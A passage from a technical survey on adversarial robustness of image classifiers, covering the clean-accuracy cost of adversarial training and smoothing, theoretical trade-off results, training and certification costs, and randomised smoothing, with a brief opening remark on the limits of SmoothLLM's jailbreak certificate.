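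SmoothLLM's certificate depends on an assumption about the attack, unlike the randomised smoothing certificate for images. It covers only suffixes that stop working once at least k characters are changed, for an assumed k, and the defender cannot know k for an attack that nobody has tried yet. A jailbreak that works through its meaning may have no small k, because a model can often still understand a sentence with several wrong letters.

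## What smoothing costs in accuracy

Training an image classifier to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on unperturbed images, typically by 4 to 14 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. On the standard benchmarks, it seems avoidable in principle at the usual perturbation radii. Much of the loss arises because networks have too few training images, and sometimes too few parameters, to learn a decision boundary that is both robust and accurate.

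### The gap in published models

Papers on robust models rarely mention how accurate an ordinary network of the same design would be. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench ranking.

| Benchmark and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the same or a related architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only | Mean gap between the ten most robust models and the best ordinary model |
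|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |

In 94 of 184 matches, no one had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related one. This makes the 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 doubtful. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its related network. This implies an accuracy of 95.34% for the related network, which is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier benchmark. A similar network has only 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point figure from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from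 only ten models.

The last column also includes effects other than robustness, because the best ordinary models can differ from the robust ones in architecture and training data. The gap has narrowed over time. Mean clean accuracy was 62.6% for robust ImageNet models from 2019 and 77.4% for those from 2024, the newest in the catalogue.

All these models used some form of adversarial training, but only some used a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison for the penalty itself because they trained the same networks with PGD and with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 82.92% clean accuracy after PGD training and 79.67% after TRADES, while its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 47.62%. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger network had 47.79% clean accuracy after PGD training and 51.14% after TRADES, with almost identical robustness. The KL penalty therefore does not consistently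 reduce clean accuracy more than ordinary adversarial training does.

### When the data force a trade-off

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in the one-dimensional example from Zhang and colleagues, where the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε. The classifier that follows the labels exactly has a robust accuracy of 0%, and no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%. As the weight of the TRADES penalty grows from zero towards infinity, the best solution moves from the exact classifier to one that gives every input the same label.

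This result depends on how narrow the intervals are. If each were 10ε wide, only the inputs within ε of an edge, a fifth of the total, would be vulnerable, so the exact classifier would have 80% robust accuracy. If gaps of at least 2ε separated the classes, a classifier could match every label and still be fully robust.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) discusses an earlier example by Tsipras and colleagues with many input values. One value equals the label, 1 or −1, but has the wrong sign in a small share of cases, say 5%. Suppose there are 784 other values, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. Adding up these 784 values gives the right answer 99.7% of the time, because most of the noise cancels. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.2 towards the other class reduces this to 0.3%.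 A classifier that uses only the first value resists the attack, but its accuracy on unaltered inputs is 95%.

### How far apart real images are

In both examples, a small perturbation can move an input into a region that belongs to another class. Yang and colleagues tested whether this also happens with real images by finding, for every training image, the nearest training image with a different label in the ℓ∞ norm. Their datasets included Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

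| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The measurements for the last two datasets exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger in all four datasets. Every ratio is above 2, so the regions an attacker can reach around images of different classes do not overlap.

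Yang and colleagues then proved that such data allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest value. For an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other fᵢ is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The answer therefore cannot change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual radius.

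This proof has two gaps. First, it depends on the distances between all possible images of different classes, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that closer pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. Second, nobody can build this classifier without knowing every image in each class, so its existence doesn't show that a network could learn it from examples.

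*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that the second gap can matter. It describes a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy for any of them, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing. In each distribution, the sign of one fragile input value always gives the label. The other values determine the label robustly, but through a rule that differs between distributions, and the training data contain too little information about it.

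### Local Lipschitz constants by training method

Yang and colleagues also examined what existing methods learn in practice. For each test image x, they searched within the radius for the neighbour x′ that maximised

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

and averaged the results over the test set. The search took ten gradient steps, so it can underestimate the true values. The table compares these local Lipschitz constants with accuracy on clean images and under 10-step PGD.

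| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: constant | Restricted ImageNet: clean | Restricted ImageNet: PGD | Restricted ImageNet: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 | 93.47% | 7.89% | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.5 | 88.51% | 62.14% | 887 |
| Local linearity | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.7 | 93.44% | 52.62% | 4,796 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 | 90.33% | 82.25% | 288 |
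| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.0 | 92.27% | 79.90% | 2,145 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 | 88.92% | 82.13% | 201 |

The more robust networks generally have smaller constants, but the constant alone does not determine robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 produced nearly the same constant, yet the TRADES network was twice as accurate under attack. The constant also depends on the scale of the outputs, so it has to be compared with the margin.

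Yang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining accuracy gap to poor generalisation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of its training images when they were clean and about 93% when they were attacked. On test images, those figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%.

To test this explanation, they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network's clean accuracy rose less, from 95.85% to 96.66%, so the gap between the two networks fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best robust network with dropout had 86.43% clean accuracy, still more than 7 points below the ordinary network.

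### Too few training images

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect solution exists and every added label is correct. Suppose a linear model has two features that are always zero in its training data. Their true weights are 1 and 0, but many other weights fit the data equally well, and the method picks the smallest, so it sets both to 0.

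A developer now adds one correctly labelled example where both features equal 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the features have mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75. A second, different example would determine both weights exactly and remove the error.

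Robust training also adds correctly labelled points close to the training images, and a network trained on too little data can fit these points in ways that make it less accurate on other inputs. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

They then used robust self-training to add 500,000 unlabelled images, which an ordinary network labelled first. For linear regression without label noise, they proved that this method, given unlimited unlabelled data, never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model that supplies the labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255.

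| Training | Clean, labelled images only | Clean, with unlabelled images | Robust, labelled images only | Robust, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The 500,000 extra images made both robust networks more accurate and more robust. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same images. Compared this way, the accuracy gap between the robust and ordinary networks fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES. Limited data therefore explains a large part of the accuracy loss, but the extra images did not eliminate it.

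### Too few parameters

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of a model with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is

L ≥ (τ/σ) × √(nd/p)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and τ is how far the model's mean squared training error lies below σ². The theorem has four main conditions:

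- The labels contain some noise that the inputs can't predict, so σ² is above zero.
- The model's training error is below σ², which means that it has fitted part of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry: any function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value at nearly all of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
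- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.

The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of 1 and −1. Under isoperimetry, a single function with Lipschitz constant L has a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of fitting all n labels, because its values at most inputs must be close together. If the developer can choose among N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so a fit is very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L². With L around 1, fitting the labels takes about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough if the function doesn't have to be smooth.

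MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but digits vary in far fewer independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke consider an effective dimension d between 15 and 150. At d = 50, a smooth fit needs about 3 million parameters. With 60,000 parameters, the Lipschitz constant would be at least about √50, or 7 times that of the smooth fit. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

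Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the theorem concerns ℓ2 distances and training error, while the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images. They estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on the full collection of 14 million images. The usual benchmark has about 1.3 million training images, which would make the estimate roughly ten times smaller.

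Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves the law's rate under weaker conditions, including for training examples that depend on one another. The law can fail when parameter size is not limited, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing three-layer networks that break it. For two-layer ReLU networks, however, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for weights of any size, up to one logarithmic factor.

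Rescaling a classifier's logits changes its Lipschitz constant, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses the average distance to the decision boundary instead. For finite sets of possible classifiers, the paper proves that a classifier that fits noisy training data has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and plays the role of the parameter count. A large average distance therefore again requires p to be around nd. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had boundaries farther from the data.

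Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 result that models that train only the last layer, on top of random features, stay fragile at any size. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer could avoid the law by stopping training before the model fits the noise. But compressing a large robust network into a small one generally doesn't help, because the same bound applies to the small network.

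When Yang and colleagues strengthened smoothing on MNIST by raising the TRADES weight β from 1 to 6, a small network lost accuracy but a larger one did not. In the smaller network, clean accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.54%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 96.60% to 93.68%. Its accuracy on the training images also fell, from 99.81% to 97.50%, because it was too small to fit them under the stronger smoothing. In the larger network, clean accuracy stayed at about 99.6% and accuracy under PGD rose from 98.10% to 98.73%. LipNeXt's clean accuracy also rose with its size.

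### How λ and the radius set the price

The first increases in the penalty weight λ usually reduce accuracy the least. At the model weights that minimise the fit term, its slope is zero, so a small change in those weights worsens the fit only in proportion to the square of the change. The smoothness penalty usually has a slope there, so it falls in direct proportion to the change. A small λ shifts the model's weights roughly in proportion to λ, so smoothness improves with λ while the fit worsens with λ². This matches Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where each further increase in β gave a smaller gain in robustness relative to the clean accuracy lost.

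The radius ε sets the size of the region around each image in which the model must give the same answer. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments, raising the radius of adversarial training from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. Once the radius exceeds half the distance between two images of different classes, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because an attacker can turn both into the same image. For the closest such pair in CIFAR-10, this happens at about 27/255.

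A developer can reduce the drop in accuracy by using a smaller radius for some images. Wang and colleagues did this for images close to the decision boundary, and added a penalty that makes the output at a mixture of two attacked images match the mixture of the outputs for their clean versions. Compared with PGD training on CIFAR-10, the two changes together raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Other training choices can affect the drop much more. For example, TASER lowered clean accuracy far more when training used data augmentation.

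### When smoothing raises clean accuracy

Smoothing can also make a model more accurate on clean inputs, especially when labels are scarce. Virtual adversarial training helped far more on MNIST with 100 labels than with 60,000. SMART helped BERT most on the task with the fewest examples, although the smoothness penalty was only one of its two components.

These gains seem to conflict with Raghunathan and colleagues' finding that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy most when the training set was small. The results probably differ because the methods had different aims and data. Miyato and colleagues chose the radius that gave the best clean accuracy and smoothed the model around thousands of unlabelled images. Adversarial training sets the radius to match the expected attack and uses only the labelled images. When Raghunathan and colleagues combined a small radius with robust self-training,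 clean accuracy was higher than after ordinary training at every training-set size they tried.

The cost in accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image raised accuracy under the most damaging change from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. With robust self-training, the figures were 75.1% and 95.8%. New photographs often show objects tilted or off-centre, so learning to ignore those changes probably helps with clean images, whereas photographs almost never contain the pixel patterns that PGD finds.

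## What smoothing costs in computation

Smoothing methods differ in how much computation they need and when they need it. Most regularisers slow down training but not prediction. Randomised smoothing adds little computation to training, but each certificate requires running the network thousands of times. Lipschitz networks need extra computation in their layers during training, but can then certify an image with almost no additional work.

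### Counting passes

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training uses one of each per weight update. Flattening penalties add no passes, because they depend only on outputs the network has already computed. Adversarial training adds a forward and a backward pass for each of its K PGD steps, for a total of 2(K + 1) passes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes for a gradient penalty, since double backpropagation also backpropagates through the gradient calculation.

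With one power iteration, virtual adversarial training takes six passes through the network for a labelled image. Miyato and colleagues state that the penalty needs at most two pairs of forward and backward passes. The first pair finds the sensitive direction, and the second computes the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights. The label loss adds a third pair, whose forward pass also supplies the clean output used in the penalty. An unlabelled image takes five passes because it has no label loss to backpropagate.

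TRADES with ten search steps uses 20 passes to find the attacked image, then a forward and a backward pass for each of the clean and attacked images, for a total of 24. Teymourian and colleagues list 12 forward and 11 backward passes because they count the final backward pass through both images as one.

| Training method | Passes per batch | Relative to ordinary training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
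| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | Reported |
| Single-step adversarial training | 4 | 2 | Reported |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 | Reported |
| Virtual adversarial training, one power iteration | 6 | 3 | Derived |
| Adversarial training, PGD-3 | 8 | 4 | Reported |
| Adversarial training, PGD-10 | 22 | 11 | Reported |
| TRADES, ten steps | 24 | 12 | Derived |

Measured times can follow these counts closely. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B transformer on eight V100 graphics processors (GPUs) and measured 0.749 seconds per batch for ordinary training, 1.848 for the gradient penalty and 2.943 for PGD-3. The gradient penalty therefore took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, as predicted, and PGD-3 took 3.9 times as long, against a predicted 4. Starting from a pre-trained network cut a full run from roughly three weeks to about one.

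In 2019, Finlay and Oberman trained robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs. Multi-step adversarial training had taken other teams more than a week on dozens or hundreds of GPUs. Finlay and Oberman reported that training took only 50% longer than usual, although their finite-difference penalty needs at least one extra forward and one extra backward pass, which should double the training time. Work that every method shares, such as loading images, may explain the difference.

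### Single-step training and its sudden failures

Single-step adversarial training needs less than a fifth as many passes as PGD-10, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its robustness to stronger attacks. This often happens within one epoch, and accuracy under the one-step attack can then exceed clean accuracy, so a developer who monitored only that attack would miss the collapse. In one CIFAR-10 test by Teymourian and colleagues, the collapsed networks averaged 83.8% clean accuracy and 69.7% under the one-step attack, but 0% under AutoAttack.

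To keep the network from overfitting to one perturbation size, Teymourian and colleagues' remedy, SORA, varies the size according to how sharply the loss bends:

1. Add random noise to the image and compute the gradient g of the loss.
2. Move each pixel value in the direction of its gradient's sign, by a random amount between 0 and α*.
3. Update the weights on the resulting image. Extend the same backward pass to the input, which gives the gradient g′ there.
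4. Compute v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁, which compares the slope after the step with the slope before it, and add it to a running average.
5. For the next batch, set α* = α₀/(1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε.

The formula comes from treating the loss as a quadratic. If the slope falls by a fraction 1 − v over a step of length α, it reaches zero after a distance of α/(1 − v), where the loss peaks. SORA replaces α with a constant α₀ of 0.02, so the step size α* is about 10/255 when v is 0.5 and about 5/255 when v is 0. If the loss is nearly linear, v is close to 1 and the step takes its maximum size. The calculation reuses gradients from ordinary single-step training, so the method still needs four passes.

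On CIFAR-10, SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.8%. This was about the same as N-FGSM, an older single-step method that starts from larger random noise, which reached 44.0%. PGD-10 training reached 46.2%. SORA's advantage was clearest on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where it kept 35.5% accuracy, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM with its usual settings.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods in one codebase, with the same networks and training schedule and three runs each. SORA was not among them. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with ± giving the standard deviation across runs.

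| Method | Main idea | Training time | Peak memory | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | Random start before the step | 32 minutes | 1.39 GB | 43.1 ± 5.3% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Random start with smoother convergence | 30 minutes | 1.95 GB | 48.6 ± 0.4% |
| LIET | Removes label information to prevent the collapse | 43 minutes | 1.40 GB | 50.0 ± 0.2% |
| ELLE | Penalises non-linearity of the loss | 49 minutes | 2.50 GB | 32.5 ± 25.3% |
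| GradAlign | Penalises differences between nearby gradients | 94 minutes | 2.01 GB | 48.0 ± 0.6% |
| PGD with weight averaging | Multi-step search | 117 minutes | 1.39 GB | 50.5 ± 0.2% |

LIET, which Pan and Yao developed with two colleagues in 2025, came within half a point of PGD training and took 37% as long. On Tiny ImageNet, it matched PGD (19.9% against 19.8%) and took 40% as long. ELLE's large spread is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so a single good run is weak evidence that a fast method is reliable.

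Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. Some of these methods beat plain PGD training by more than five points on CIFAR-10, but they used a running average of the network's weights, and the PGD baseline apparently did not. When PGD training also used weight averaging, the best single-step methods performed about as well.

Reliability also varied between datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between outputs at neighbouring inputs, had 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet it had 10.2%, about half the accuracy of PGD with averaging.

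### Memory

More search steps take more time but hardly any more memory, because PGD can discard the intermediate results of each step before starting the next. TRADES needs more memory than PGD because its weight update runs through the clean and attacked outputs together. Teymourian and colleagues estimate that the part of its memory use that grows with batch size is about three times PGD's.

Some fast methods save time by reusing information from earlier epochs, which can take a lot of memory. Storing a perturbation at 32-bit precision for each of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images would take about 4.9 GB. On that dataset, Pan and Yao measured 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from earlier gradients, and 4.6 GB for PGD with averaging. The memory use of ATAS grows with the size of the dataset, and Teymourian and colleagues could not run it on Tiny ImageNet with their GPU.

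### The cost of tuning λ

Developers normally need a separate training run for each value of λ they try. Six single-step runs require more passes than one PGD-10 run, so a fast method loses its speed advantage if it needs that much tuning.

The best value of λ may not carry over to another dataset. When Teymourian and colleagues tried six values for ELLE, the smallest, 1,000, gave the best accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but 16,000 was best on PathMNIST. None of the five values they tried for GradAlign gave more than 8.7% accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST. Virtual adversarial training is easier to tune, since Miyato and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and adjusted only the radius.

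Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings on every dataset, but they had chosen two of the three settings on PathMNIST, where SORA looked best. Across 27 combinations of settings, SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under 10-step PGD ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%. Tuning also helped N-FGSM, which reached 37.1% on PathMNIST, although the same settings lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA's lead on PathMNIST is therefore smaller when N-FGSM is tuned for that dataset.

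### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network needs no attack search, so an update takes one forward and one backward pass. The extra cost comes from controlling each layer's constant, and it depends on the method:

- Power iteration adds repeated multiplications by each weight matrix. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet, which relies on it, sometimes overflowed in a 16-bit number format, so they had to train it with 32-bit numbers.
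- Fourier transforms produce complex numbers. BRONet, which uses them, therefore needs about as much memory and computation as a network using 64-bit numbers, and can't take full advantage of hardware built for low precision.
- Orthogonalisation may require a matrix inverse, a matrix square root or a similar decomposition at every update. LipNeXt's approximation needs at most five extra matrix multiplications for most updates.

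Hu and colleagues compared training speeds on ImageNet using a machine with eight H100 GPUs, with LipNeXt in its 16-bit format.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt model trained faster than BRONet, even though it has about twelve times as many parameters. Part of this speed advantage comes from training with 16-bit numbers, so it would shrink if the other designs could also train reliably in that format. The largest network trained on two machines, and its training time is converted to the equivalent for one machine.

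Once the Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an image takes a single forward pass.

### Randomised smoothing pays at test time

Training with random noise needs only the usual forward and backward passes. Lin and colleagues measured certification with 100,000 noisy copies of each image at 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image, using A100 GPUs. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one GPU would take 71 days. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, even a compact CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds per image.

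Larger radii need many more samples. If the top class's true vote share is p, all n votes go to it with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on p after a unanimous vote is 0.001^(1/n), which gives the limit of about 3.8σ for 100,000 votes. With 1,000 votes the limit is 2.5σ, and with a million it is 4.3σ. Going from 100,000 votes to a million thus takes ten times as much computation but extends the maximum radius by only about 14%.

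Many images can be certified without the full sample. A 2024 method in Lin and colleagues' comparison uses confidence bounds that stay valid as votes accumulate. It cut the time to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy.

Newer methods reduce the sampling further by weakening the guarantee. Lin and colleagues' approximation takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, and on the Raspberry Pi it cuts the time from 691 seconds to 1.4. However, its results are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

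*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) presents ProxC, a method whose guarantee holds on average across inputs instead of for each one. ProxC first runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images to set a score threshold. For a new image, it adds noise once and approves the prediction if the network's score exceeds the threshold. The threshold is set so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved after an attack has changed their prediction.

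On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, at a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 56% of images, while full smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies certified 70%. ProxC takes one pass to approve an image and 50 to find the smoothed classifier's answer, for a total of 51 passes instead of 2,000. Calibrating on 500 images takes about a million passes, which the savings offset after roughly 500 new images. If ProxC runs the full certificate whenever it would otherwise reject an image, it approves 72% of images with an average of 829 passes per image.

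The saving is harder to achieve at larger radii. To allow for an attack of length r, the calibration must keep the rate of wrong approvals below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ )

At σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. With 500 calibration images, the method cannot establish a rate below 1/501, or about 0.2%, so it must reject every image at a radius of 0.75. A version that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image works at that radius and still needs only one pass to approve a new image.

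The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, not of approved inputs, so if ProxC approves 56% of inputs, almost 9% of its approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The error rate can be higher for particular classes, and the guarantee no longer holds if the clean inputs stop resembling the calibration images. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.
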